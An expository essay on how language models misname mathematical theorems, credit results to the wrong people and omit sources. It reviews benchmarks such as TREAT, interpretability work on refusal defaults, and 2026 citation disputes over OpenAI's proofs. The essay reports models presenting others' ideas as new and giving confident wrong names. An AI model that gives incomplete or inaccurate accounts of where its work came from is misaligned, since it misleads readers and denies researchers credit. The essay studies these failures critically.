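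Each model could give up to 600,000 names. Counting only valid names that include the word "theorem", Llama 3 70B produced 1,432 different ones, GPT-4o 702, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 120 and Gemini 1.5 Flash 100. The most frequent were classics such as the Pythagorean theorem, Fermat's Last Theorem and Gödel's incompleteness theorems. A top name often made up more than 5% of a model's valid responses, whereas a name that appeared once in every list of 20 valid names would make up exactly 5%.

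The models could apparently have named more theorems than they did. Li and colleagues used a refinement of Turing's idea to estimate how many more names would appear with further questions, based on how many had appeared only once or a few times. They put the total at 1,189 for GPT-4o and 515 for Gemini 1.5 Flash. So the models could often have produced rare names, but they kept repeating the famous ones even when instructed not to.

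The study suggests, but doesn't prove, that a model unsure of a theorem's name will fall back on a famous one. Its prompt contained no statements to identify, so no model could misname one. A mathematical statement is a strong clue, and may outweigh the general popularity of a name. The models are also old, the newest dating from early 2025. Fame also wouldn't explain ChatGPT's choice of the fundamental theorem of linear algebra, which is far less famous than the fundamental theorem of algebra but much closer in subject.

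Patterns other than popularity could also mislead a model. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) tested the effect of spurious correlations, which are patterns in the data that don't reliably indicate the answer. As the correlation grew stronger, models responded "I don't know" less often to questions about unknown people and made up an answer more often. Mathematics has many such patterns. For example, Stefan Banach's name is attached to several central theorems of functional analysis, the study of infinite-dimensional spaces, so it is a plausible guess for other results in the field. Finding out whether models overuse such names would require testing them on theorem statements.

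### Recognizing a name without knowing the answer

Researchers can also look for the cause inside a model. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models at the time. The researchers identified "features", patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognizable concepts, and traced how they affect one another. They found that the model declines to answer by default, because a group of "can't answer" features is active whenever a user asks a question. Features for familiar people or topics suppress this group.

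When researchers asked the model which sport Michael Jordan plays, it recognized the name, its default refusal switched off, and it answered basketball. When they asked the same about Michael Batkin, an unknown name, it declined to answer. They then activated the "known answer" features while asking about Batkin, and the model said he plays chess. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because changing the features changed the answer.

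The mechanism can fail without experimental intervention when the model recognizes a name but lacks the fact in question. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. When they asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it declined to answer. In the Karpathy case, some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline.

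The Karpathy response is a misattribution, and the same thing could happen with theorems, though this is a guess because the experiments were about people, sports and papers. A request for a theorem by Gauss contains a very familiar name, which could switch off the model's default of declining to answer, whether or not it has the right theorem. The evidence is also incomplete. Some interventions failed, such as activating the "unknown name" features to make the model decline the question about Jordan. Anthropic also cautions that even on short prompts its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation.

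Later work supports one half of this account but complicates the other, because it shows that a model can recognize a name without having reliable facts about it. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) studied four small Polish models, using famous, obscure and invented names of athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Measures of internal activity separated famous names from invented ones almost perfectly, even in the smallest model, with scores from 0.95 to 1.00, where 0.5 is chance. Yet there were no athletes among the 42 famous ones for whom the smallest model answered correctly every time, and only 19 for whom the largest did, under a strict grading rule that also penalized some cut-off answers. The small models' typical mistake was to identify the athlete correctly and add an invented achievement.

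But these models showed hardly any sign of declining by default. In 2,520 answers about athletes, two thirds of them about obscure or invented people, Brzezinka found two refusals and one hedged response. The models had an internal signal of unfamiliarity, but it had almost no effect on what they wrote. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) reports that, in a panel of models asked about people, some often declined while others always produced a confident biography. The default that Anthropic found is therefore not a general property of language models, and probably depends on how developers train them.

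*Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on 200 invented species of microbe, with "NA" as an option for unknown species. The share of made-up answers ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5 nano to 92% for a small Llama model. A low rate on a test like this is reassuring about invented names, but it is little evidence about misnaming, in which the name is real and usually familiar. A model that rejects every invented theorem could still call one of Gauss's theorems by the name of another.

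## True statements given the wrong theorem's name

Measuring misnaming requires true statements with known names. Famous formulas in their usual form are probably too easy a test, so Mazdarani and Toxtli of Clemson University disguised the formulas in TREAT, their August 2026 benchmark. The best of the six models they tested named the right theorem 61% of the time.

### The disguised theorems

Mazdarani and Toxtli began with 2,456 pages of English Wikipedia and kept 737 named results that had a usable formula and recoverable assumptions. For each result, they gave GPT-5 Pro the name, the usual statement, the assumptions and a type of rewriting. The model wrote a new version and a note on how to recover the original. This produced 29,480 versions, an average of 40 per theorem.

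Their paper lists eleven types of rewriting. Linear algebra is enough to show how three of them work (the examples are the writer's own, not items from TREAT):

- A residual rewriting turns an equation into the claim that some quantity is zero. The rank–nullity theorem for a matrix with n columns becomes (rank + dimension of the null space − n)² = 0. For the two-row matrix A from earlier, this is (1 + 2 − 3)² = 0.
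- An optimization rewriting turns an inequality a ≤ b into the claim that the smallest value of (b − a − s)², over all s ≥ 0, is zero. In the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a is the absolute value of the inner product of two vectors and b is the product of their lengths. For (1, 2) and (3, 1), a is 5 and b is √50, or about 7.07, so s ≈ 2.07 makes the square zero. If a were larger than b, then b − a would be negative, and subtracting s could only move it further from zero.
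- A proof-intermediate rewriting replaces the theorem's condition with an equivalent lemma or a fact from its proof. The equality of row and column rank could become the claim that every matrix whose column space has dimension r is a product CR, where R has r rows.

The researchers then used Gemini 3.1 Pro to check whether each version was equivalent to the original, and excluded any that it labelled wrong, stronger, weaker or unclear. Where possible, they also ran Z3, a program that searches for counterexamples to logical formulas, which found none. They inspected 100 versions by hand, ten for each of ten theorems, and saw no mistakes. Finding no mistakes in a sample of 100 is still compatible with an error rate of about 3%, or somewhat more here, because versions of the same theorem are not independent.

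Each model received a list of theorem names and reported which ones it knew. The test used a sample of 160 theorems that every model reported knowing, with six versions of each, for 960 items. Proof-intermediate versions make up 415 of these, optimization versions 125 and residual versions only 10. The models saw the rewritten statement with just enough text to make sense of it, and were told to answer "NONE" if they could not responsibly name a theorem.

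### Right names, wrong names and no name

The table shows how the 960 answers divide up for each model. The counts follow from the percentages that Mazdarani and Toxtli report.

| Model | Right name | Other theorem from the right field | Wrong name | No name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 583 | 35 | 171 | 171 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 507 | 10 | 78 | 365 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 504 | 12 | 159 | 285 |
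| Gemma 3 27B | 451 | 8 | 50 | 451 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 450 | 6 | 24 | 480 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 107 | 3 | 19 | 831 |

GPT-5.4 Pro named the right theorem on 60.73% of items and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 52.50%, but these two models also gave wrong names most often. The researchers counted 21.7% of the names from GPT-5.4 Pro as wrong, and 23.6% of those from Gemini 3.1 Pro. The figure was 5.0% for Qwen3 Coder 480B, which named a theorem on only half the items.

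These percentages leave out names that belong to a different theorem in the right field, such as one analysis theorem in place of another, which the researchers counted separately. Those are still misnamings. With them included, about 26% of the names from GPT-5.4 Pro and about 25% of those from Gemini 3.1 Pro did not match the expected name.

The researchers sorted the theorems into five broad fields, with more than half in analysis. If a model picked wrong names at random from the test's own theorems, about 35% of them would land in the right field. The right-field column shows only 7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) to 20% (Qwen3 Coder) for the inexact names, and it would be strange for informed guesses to do worse than random ones. Perhaps the grading could assign a field only to names in TREAT's own list, so that any unlisted name counted as wrong. If so, some of the "wrong" names could be acceptable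 variants. That would weaken the argument of Mazdarani and Toxtli, who take the small number of right-field answers as a sign that variant names had little effect on the results.

Algebra and linear algebra account for 180 items, on 30 theorems. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 57%, followed by GPT-5.4 Pro at 50%, Qwen3 Coder at 48%, Gemma 3 27B at 47%, Gemma 3 12B at 46% and GPT-OSS at 11%. With only 30 theorems, most of these differences are too small to be meaningful. Optimization was the hardest of the common types of rewriting. The six models averaged 37.9% on it, compared with about 45% on proof-intermediate versions.

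The overall ranking is also uncertain. When the researchers accounted for the fact that six items share each theorem, GPT-5.4 Pro's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma 3 12B was no longer statistically significant. Surprisingly, Gemma 3 12B, a small model from 2025, tied with Gemini 3.1 Pro and beat the larger Gemma. It gave 595 names to the larger model's 509, which helped its score because abstaining never earned a point.

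### Hints and false names

Mazdarani and Toxtli next tried to recover some of the missing names. When any of three models gave no name or an answer in an invalid format, they let it try again. In some runs, the second prompt included a hint about the theorem's field or the type of rewriting. They did not retry items on which the model had given a wrong name.

Such a prompt could also push a model to name a theorem when there is none. To test this, they put their 960 invalid or altered statements, each close to a real theorem, through the same second step, as if a first attempt had failed. *MAMUT* (2025), an earlier project with 71 named formulas, describes one way to create such a statement, which is to falsify the Pythagorean theorem by deleting the word "right-angled".

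In the table below, the percentages are for the 960 valid items, and the numbers in brackets are for false names given to the 960 invalid statements.

| Model | First attempt | Retry without a hint | Field hint | Rewriting hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 46.88% | 74.90% (0) | 77.50% (0) | 73.65% (0) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 52.81% | 60.83% (93) | 70.10% (0) | 59.48% (117) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 46.98% | 58.33% (185) | 63.12% (329) | 60.73% (88) |

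Every kind of second attempt helped on the valid items, so the models could often produce a name they had failed to give at first. But the number of false names they gave for invalid statements varied widely. With field hints, Gemma 3 27B found 155 more correct names on the valid items and gave 329 false names on the invalid statements, a rate of 34%. The same hints caused no false names from Gemma 3 12B, although a retry without any hint caused 93. It would be hard to predict which prompt is safe for which model.

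Formatting errors partly explain the large gains for Qwen3 Coder. A quarter of its first answers (25.21%) were not in the required format. The named and unnamed answers add up to 960, so they must include the malformed ones. If most of the malformed answers were counted as giving no name, up to half of this model's apparent caution was a formatting problem that a second attempt could fix.

### Penalizing wrong names

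TREAT's main score counts a wrong name the same as no name, which rewards guessing, as the previous section explained. A penalty of 3 points for each wrong answer suits a reader who wants a name only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. Mazdarani and Toxtli did not publish such a score, so the writer calculated the following table from their counts. A right name earns 1 point, no name earns 0, and every inexact name incurs the penalty, even if it comes from the right field. The totals are scaled to 100 items.

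| Model | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 60.7 | 39.3 | −3.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 52.8 | 43.6 | 25.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52.5 | 34.7 | −0.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 47.0 | 40.9 | 28.9 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 46.9 | 43.8 | 37.5 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 11.1 | 8.9 | 4.3 |

At a penalty of 3, GPT-5.4 Pro scores 583 − 3 × 206 = −35 points on 960 items, or about −4 per 100. It falls from first place to last, and a model that always answered "NONE" would beat it. Qwen3 Coder comes first with 450 − 3 × 30 = 360 points, or about 38 per 100. It overtakes GPT-5.4 Pro once the penalty exceeds about 0.76.

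The scores depend on a few choices. If wrong names from the right field aren't penalized, GPT-5.4 Pro scores about +7 at a penalty of 3, still below Qwen3 Coder's score of about 39. The models also weren't told about any penalty. They might have abstained more if they had been, though the experiments in the previous section give little reason to expect a large change. Each answer included a confidence score, so it should be possible to check whether wrong names came with lower confidence. If they did, a user could discard low-confidence names.

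### What the failures have in common with ordinary misnaming

TREAT's failures don't directly measure how often models misname theorems in ordinary use. Mazdarani and Toxtli asked for a brief statement of each theorem but did not grade it, so they didn't verify that the models knew the theorems. They also didn't test the same 160 theorems in their usual form, so it is unclear how many of the failures are due to the disguise.

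The familiarity check also ran in the opposite direction from the test, giving the models a name and asking for the content. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) found that direction can matter when they tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Their direct questions followed the order of the source text, and their reverse questions asked for whatever the text mentioned first. Among the facts that GPT-5 could reproduce in their original context, it correctly answered 82.9% of the direct questions and 74% of the reverse ones.

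Texts often introduce a theorem by name and then state it, so naming a theorem from its statement is usually a reverse question. But the effect is probably too small to explain most of TREAT's failures. GPT-5's gap was 9 points and shrank to 2 when the model could reason before answering, whereas GPT-5.4 Pro missed 39% of TREAT's items. Calderon and colleagues also found that rare facts are harder to recall than popular ones, even when a model has stored them. Rarity could matter more, because Wikipedia has pages on many obscure theorems.

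The definition of an equivalent version is also a problem. Mazdarani and Toxtli require that, under the theorem's assumptions, the new condition holds exactly when the original does. But the original always holds under those assumptions because it is a theorem, so by this definition alone, any other true statement about the same objects would qualify. The notes on how to get back to the original are meant to prevent this, and the Z3 checks avoid it by treating a and b as arbitrary numbers. But Z3 can't always handle proof-intermediate versions, the largest group in the test. In the example with the product CR, a reader could sensibly answer "rank factorization" instead of the equality of row and column rank, and the grading would count this as wrong.

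A model can also drop a condition when it restates a result. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Objects Without Morphisms*, studied this by having seven models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, restate results in the language of a neighboring field. For example, a model might restate "every vector space has a basis" in terms of modules, which are more general because their scalars need not allow division. Some modules have no basis, so the restatement has to add that the scalars form a field.

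When the models moved to a more general language, 60.6% of their versions covered more objects than the original, and none covered fewer. This doesn't always make a statement false, since some results hold for all modules. Telling the models to state every required condition helped, and 89.2% of the versions then included the condition. GPT-5 Pro was given the assumptions when it wrote TREAT's items, which probably reduced the problem there. The finding still calls for caution, because a statement missing a condition may be false or may match a more general theorem with a different name.

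The choice of models is another weakness. The researchers used GPT-5 Pro to write the versions and Gemini 3.1 Pro to select which to keep, then tested GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They acknowledge that construction and evaluation were not fully independent. This may have favored those two models, for example if Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected versions it had difficulty identifying, but the results don't show whether this happened.

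TREAT also leaves out true statements that have no conventional name, such as the fact about row spaces and transposes, so it doesn't measure how often models give such statements a name.

Hardly anyone would write the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality as a minimization problem. A student or researcher is much more likely to describe a result in words or in the notation of another field.

### More ordinary wording

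The effect of such everyday differences seems to depend on how much of the vocabulary changes. Calderon and colleagues compared questions that closely followed Wikipedia's wording with more natural versions, and found no significant effect in 104 statistical tests. But their questions were about general facts, and a natural rephrasing would usually keep the same names and terms.

Larger changes in vocabulary cause trouble for embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that a search engine can find similar texts. In *Does My Embedding Reflect That A = B?*, Ye, Rao and colleagues (2026) collected pairs of equivalent statements from different areas of mathematics, all in ordinary mathematical language. They found that leading embedding models tend to group statements by terminology rather than mathematical content.

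*MathNet* (2026) reports a similar weakness in embedding models, which had to find equivalent versions of 15,000 problems among 117,088 candidates. The best models ranked an equivalent problem first only about 5% of the time, although one of them placed it in the top five 69% of the time. Embedding models don't name theorems, but a chatbot that uses one to look up a statement could easily retrieve a similar but different result.

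A shortlist of candidates makes the task much easier. *MathAdv* (Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues, 2026) contains multiple-choice questions, written by experts, about which theorem, concept or strategy is most useful for a given problem. For example, the right choice for finding the average time until a random walk reaches either of two levels is the optional stopping theorem. GPT-5.4 answered 82.88% of the questions correctly. This score can't be compared directly with results on TREAT, because choosing a useful theorem is a different task from naming a given statement, but it suggests that models recognize many theorems they might not produce unaided.

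In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, Yue and Qu (2026) tested how a shortlist of theorems affects Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024. The model had to list the theorems in the reference proof of a geometry problem by their formal identifiers. They scored it with F1, which combines the share of listed theorems that are correct with the share of correct theorems that are listed. A perfect list scores 1. On easy problems, the model scored 0.03 without help, 0.61 with a shortlist of the right theorems and 20 others, and 0.24 with the full list of 196 theorems. Much of the difficulty was probably in the identifiers themselves, since training on formal proofs raised the unaided score to 0.46.

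An experiment in *TheoremGraph* (2026) is closer to what mathematicians need. The researchers took 149 passages from recent mathematics papers, removed a citation to a specific theorem in another paper, and asked models to recover it using web search. A fully correct answer had to give both the paper and the theorem's number.

| Model | Right paper and theorem | Right paper |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.0% | 75.2% |
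| ChatGPT 5.4 | 33.6% | 52.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.1% | 44.3% |

Even when the models found the right paper, they often cited the wrong theorem from it. The scores may be too high, since a model could search for a sentence from the passage and find the original paper with its citation intact. When the models had to use the researchers' own database of theorems instead, none got more than 28.9% fully right. But some answers that counted as wrong may have been suitable alternatives. The test used numbered results from papers, and few of these results have a conventional name.

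There appear to be no published TREAT scores for models newer than GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it is unclear how far the misnaming rate has fallen since. However, An and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 still made a related mistake, crediting results to the wrong sources in research-level proofs.

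## Credit given to the wrong mathematician, or to no one

When a model credits a theorem to the wrong person, it may be repeating an old human mistake. Mathematicians rarely name results after themselves. Others name them later, and they tend to pick the well-known person who brought the result to their attention, even if someone less famous found it first. Some results were also forgotten and then rediscovered centuries later in another culture, where they got a new name.

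In 1980, the statistician Stephen Stigler proposed the law that "no scientific discovery is named after its original discoverer." He credited the idea to the sociologist Robert Merton, so the law applies to itself. It is an exaggeration, since Kurt Gödel did prove Gödel's incompleteness theorems, but examples are easy to find. One is Stokes' theorem, which relates an integral over a surface to an integral around the surface's edge. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, stated it first, in a letter to George Gabriel Stokes. According to Rowlett (2024), in *Generative AI and accuracy in the history of mathematics*, the theorem took Stokes's name because he tended to put it in Cambridge examinations.

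A language model learns from text that often uses a theorem's conventional name but rarely corrects the attribution. Linear algebra textbooks routinely refer to "Cramer's rule", while only a few histories mention that someone else may have found the rule first. A model that reproduced such text perfectly would still repeat its historical errors.

### Nine questions for ChatGPT

Rowlett, of Sheffield Hallam University, tested how far ChatGPT repeats such misconceptions. The nine questions came from a quiz that Keith Luoma published in *The Mathematical Gazette* in 1996, in which every result has a misleading name. Rowlett told ChatGPT 3.5 to answer in one short sentence and asked the questions in Luoma's wording. The table shortens them slightly.

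| Question | ChatGPT 3.5 | Luoma |
|---|---|---|
| Who discovered Cramer's rule? | Gabriel Cramer, 18th century | Colin Maclaurin, before Cramer's textbook of 1750 |
| When did Gaussian elimination first appear in print? | Early 19th century, by Carl Friedrich Gauss | Some 1,800 years before Gauss |
| Who discovered Horner's method? | William George Horner, 19th century | Chin Chiu Shao, in a simple form, 13th century |
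| How did L'Hôpital obtain his rule? | From Johann Bernoulli, in private letters | From Bernoulli, who sold him exclusive rights to his research |
| Did Pascal discover the Pascal triangle? | No, people in China and Persia knew it earlier | Yes, but he was not the first |
| Who solved the Pell equations? | Brahmagupta, and later Fermat | Lagrange (Diophantus already knew them) |
| When did people discover the Pythagorean theorem? | Before Pythagoras, at no exact date | Similar |
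| Who first published Simpson's rule? | Thomas Simpson, 1743 | James Gregory, 1668 |
| Who originated the Taylor series? | Brook Taylor, 1715 | Gregory, with a preliminary form in 16th-century India |

Rowlett counted five of ChatGPT's answers, on Cramer, Gauss, Horner, Simpson and Taylor, as the obvious wrong one. In each case, ChatGPT repeated the name in the question. Its answer about the Pell equations doesn't match Luoma's either, but it isn't John Pell.

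Some of the five answers are worse than others. Cramer's rule gives each unknown in a system of linear equations as a ratio of two determinants. Maclaurin worked it out for small systems, whereas Cramer stated it for any number of equations, so one could defend ChatGPT's answer by saying that only the general version counts as the rule. The answer about Gaussian elimination has no such defense, because mathematicians in China had used the method many centuries before Gauss found it independently. The answer about Simpson also gets a date wrong, which Rowlett didn't mention. ChatGPT named *A New Treatise of Fluxions* as the source and dated it 1743, but Simpson published that book in 1737.

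ChatGPT did better on L'Hôpital's rule, which uses derivatives to find the limit of a fraction whose top and bottom both approach zero. It correctly named Bernoulli as the source. Its answer was one short sentence, so it understandably left out that Bernoulli had sold the rule to L'Hôpital. It also said that L'Hôpital published the rule without crediting Bernoulli, which is a little unfair because the preface to L'Hôpital's book thanks Bernoulli, though not for this rule in particular.

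Rowlett noticed that the wording of a question might matter, though it can't explain every result. "Did Pascal discover the Pascal triangle?" invites doubt, and it got a nuanced answer. "Who discovered Cramer's rule?" assumes a single discoverer, and it got a single name. But ChatGPT missed the hint in Luoma's question about "the method known as Gaussian elimination", and it correctly answered a plain question about the Pythagorean theorem. Perhaps the difference is how often the correction appears in print. Many popular books mention that the Babylonians knew the Pythagorean theorem, while hardly any mention Gregory in connection with Simpson's rule. Rowlett asked each question only once, so the test can't separate these explanations. That would require asking about the same result in both ways, for example by adding "Did Cramer discover Cramer's rule?"

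The test is out of date, since ChatGPT 3.5 was already not OpenAI's best model when Rowlett's paper appeared in February 2024. Nine questions are also too few to estimate an error rate. A fair repeat on a current model would need new questions, because Rowlett's paper is free online with all nine answers and could easily be in the training data.

### A name is not a historical claim

As with the Kronecker product, ordinary uses of the name, such as "by Gaussian elimination", are still correct. ChatGPT's answers count as misattributions because Rowlett asked about history.

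Some phrases fall between a label and a credit. In research papers, "Stokes' theorem" is a label, but "a theorem of Stokes" usually credits Stokes with the result. A fair reader should probably object if a model uses the second phrase, but not the first.

### A correct proof without its source

Wrong credit for a famous theorem mostly affects people who died long ago. It matters more in new mathematics, where the people who had the idea may still be working on it. A model's proof can be correct and contain no false citation, yet still present someone else's idea as new.

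*First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a small example. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians released ten questions from their own unpublished research as a test for AI systems. Question 10, by Tamara Kolda, was about fitting a model to a large array of data with many missing entries. One step requires solving a system of nr linear equations, which takes a standard solver on the order of n³r³ operations, or a trillion when n = 1,000 and r = 10. Kolda asked how an iterative method, which improves an approximate solution step by step, could solve the system faster.

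The group tested Gemini 3.0 Deep Think and ChatGPT 5.2 Pro. The best solution to Question 10 was correct and needed less computation than Kolda's own, thanks to an insight that Kolda hadn't had and that seemed obvious in hindsight. Because models often bring up existing solutions, Kolda searched the web for "subsampled kronecker product matvec" (matvec means matrix–vector product) and found the main idea in a paper from January 2016, but wasn't sure that this was the only source. The solution lacked appropriate citations, even though the prompt had asked for the standards of scholarship in the mathematical literature.

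The model may have taken the idea from that paper or rediscovered it. A mathematician who rediscovers an idea doesn't commit plagiarism, but is still expected to look for earlier work and cite it, and here a short search was enough to find it. Kolda planned to borrow parts of the solution and hoped "to do a better job at attribution".

An omission like this is harder to notice than a fabricated reference, which a reader can discover by looking it up. The omission leaves nothing to look up, so only someone who knows the literature, or who suspects a source and searches for it as Kolda did, will find it. It doesn't weaken the proof, because the argument is all there, whereas an unsupported premise lacks a proof as well as a source.

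If a model cites a source only when it is sure of the details, it will invent fewer references but may leave more ideas without credit. On a test that counts only false citations, this would look like an improvement.

First Proof (2026) reported a more direct measurement in October. Thirty expert reviewers graded solutions to ten new problems for correctness, exposition and attribution of earlier work. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems, but the reviewers judged the citations adequate in only four of its ten solutions, so at least three of its correct solutions had inadequate citations. ProofCouncil, a more expensive system built on the same model, solved nine and had adequate citations in seven. The sample is small, but the reviewers found that frontier models cited the literature substantially better than before. ProofCouncil's result also suggests that more work on each answer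 can improve citations without a new model.

### The charges over OpenAI's ten results

On August 1, 2026, OpenAI presented a model's answers as finished research, which nobody had done in these tests. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) introduced results that Astra had produced during development. Five days later, Howlett reported in *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* that mathematicians had objected to two of the ten.

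The first is about how densely equal balls can fill a space of 1,000 or more dimensions. OpenAI's paper improved the best estimate. Steven Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, objected that the proof depends on an argument from a 2016 paper he wrote with a collaborator, and that OpenAI's paper presented the argument as its own. Miller called the pattern "completely systematic" and said that it "points to research misconduct".

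The other result is in group theory. Mathematicians had long wondered whether every group is sofic, meaning roughly that simpler groups can approximate it faithfully, and the paper proved that at least one group is not. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, was stunned at first, but he and some colleagues then found that the key step combined ideas from two papers, published in 2016 and 2019, that Andreas Thom of the Dresden University of Technology co-wrote. Thom described the result as "creative and at the same time elementary".

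Miller complained about the paper. Fournier-Facio thought that OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to attribute the ideas correctly there, and instead blamed the company's publicity. OpenAI had originally claimed in its announcement that the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade", which is hard to reconcile with Thom's two papers. It later changed the wording, and the revised announcement includes the more modest claim that each result "resolves or makes substantial progress on a long-standing open problem".

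Miller also called the omissions deliberate, but the missing citations alone don't establish that. Kolda's example shows that a model can produce a known idea without its source when nobody intends to hide anything, and the people who publish the proof may not recognize the idea. They would still be at fault for not checking properly, but that is less serious than plagiarism.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

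On September 8, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven Millennium Prize problems that each carry a $1 million prize. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The model proved that a solution can develop a singularity in finite time, a point at which the fluid's speed becomes infinite, and OpenAI had the proof certified in Lean.

The model's approach was to have an outside force act on the fluid. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already developed this approach, as Howlett reported the same day in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. According to Riehl (2026), who relied on memory and archived copies from the Wayback Machine, the first version of OpenAI's paper didn't cite either of them, and OpenAI replaced it at 19:09 GMT that evening with a version one page longer.

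On Mathstodon, a social network for mathematicians, the user theHigherGeometer (2026) objected that the uncited work was recent and was the basis for the whole approach. The user also asked why nobody at OpenAI had simply prompted the model for a literature review, and contrasted OpenAI's paper with a statement by Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University who had worked on a related problem. Buckmaster credited Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa with the ideas behind the approach and thought that Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal.

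OpenAI had already added the citations when this post appeared on September 9. Público's *OpenAI rectifica y cita las contribuciones de dos matemáticos españoles* (2026) treated the change as a correction and said the pair's earlier work had helped OpenAI's agents find the solution.

With a great deal of help from language models, Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed by Anthropic, had extended the approach to the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Buckmaster separately alleged that OpenAI had heard about this progress and then used the same method on the full problem. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Mills, 2026) reported a further allegation that private material from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, might have played a role. It also reported an allegation that Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, had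 pushed to remove Alpöge from the authorship because of Alpöge's employer.

OpenAI denied that the pair's work had influenced its proof. "We did not use their prompt or models or proof," Bubeck told reporters. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote that the approaches appeared to be different, although Howlett described the method of the Navier–Stokes proof as similar to the pair's. The company also said that it had not accessed the pair's user data while working on the proof. But it conceded that it could not rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped to improve its models, though it called this "unlikely".

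A similar suspicion concerns one of the August results. *No. 025*, an issue of a newsletter about AI and science (Torres, 2026), relays a report that Thom and a colleague, Gábor Kun, believe material from their ChatGPT conversations about sofic groups ended up in Astra's proof. This is a secondhand account of a belief, so it is weak evidence on its own.

Without access to OpenAI's training data and records, outsiders can't settle these allegations about where a model's ideas came from. The missing citations are much easier to judge, because anyone with the expertise can compare the proof with the earlier papers. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa were due a citation even if the model had arrived at their approach unaided. The Lean certificate doesn't help with either question. Torres quotes the mathematician Olga Holtz, who argued that such verification "cannot, by itself, settle scientific credit".

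### The model's part and the publisher's

In Kolda's case, the model made the omission. The group prompted it for a complete, scholarly answer and commented on what it produced. Responsibility is harder to divide in the OpenAI cases. A model may have written a proof without naming its sources, but people at OpenAI decided to publish it, and by Fournier-Facio's account they also worked on the attributions in the August paper. OpenAI itself made the claim that there had been no progress for a decade, whoever drafted it. The quick correction to the Navier–Stokes paper suggests that the missing citations would have been easy to add before publication, but it doesn't show whether the model failed to mention Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa or someone left them out of the paper.

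The remedy depends on whether the model or the publisher is at fault. If it's the model, developers can train it to search for earlier work and can grade its citations, as First Proof's reviewers did. If it's the publisher, a better model won't be enough, and someone has to send the draft to specialists before the announcement.

OpenAI took some steps of the second kind. Its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, published on October 6 with a large set of new results, describes consultations with an independent advisory group on mathematics and AI at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. The company set up a procedure for revising papers and their citations, and committed to better citations in future releases.

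Credit was again a problem seven weeks later, in OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which underlies the physics of the strong nuclear force, exists as a well-defined mathematical theory in four dimensions. OpenAI had given the proof to a committee of five experts, who checked both the mathematics and the attribution. In their November 25 statement, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported that the formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to establish the announced result, and that the submission then passed the committee's own stronger tests. They also wrote that the earlier work on which the construction rests "is not properly credited".

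The statement doesn't name the earlier work or include a reply from OpenAI, so readers can't judge from it how serious the omission was. It also doesn't attribute the fault to the model or the company. But unlike the objections in August and September, this one came from reviewers OpenAI had approached, who had studied the proof before its release.

Some people had criticized the committee for withholding the proof during its review. Douglas and colleagues replied that the two shortcomings were a good argument for holding such material for a short, fixed period, so that it could be released with an account of what it does and doesn't establish. But they thought the physics community should set such a policy, and that they should not delay anything further until it had discussed one. They therefore released the rest of OpenAI's material the same day, marking each item as unassessed and listing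 the problems they already knew of.

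## Invented lemmas and misapplied theorems in research proofs

A proof has a gap if it relies on a lemma that nobody has proved or applies a theorem where its conditions fail, whereas using an idea without credit doesn't affect the proof's validity. Such gaps are hard to spot in research mathematics, where even a specialist may not know every real result in the field.

First Proof, whose Question 10 raised the problem of credit, also recorded many such errors. In February 2026, Abouzaid and colleagues tested Gemini 3.0 Deep Think and ChatGPT 5.2 Pro with two prompts, one of which told the models to reason through each answer without searching the web. The mathematicians already had their own proofs, each about five pages or less, and commented on the best attempts at their questions.

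The best answers to Questions 9 and 10 were essentially correct. Most of the others had serious gaps or errors. The comments cover selected answers, so they show what went wrong but not how often errors occurred.

### Lemmas that don't exist

Question 5, by Andrew Blumberg of Columbia University, is in homotopy theory, which studies the properties of shapes that survive stretching and bending. It concerns the "slice filtration", which sorts objects with symmetries into levels, roughly by the dimension of the pieces needed to build them. Blumberg asked for a definition of a new variant of this filtration and a way to determine an object's level from the parts that the symmetries leave in place.

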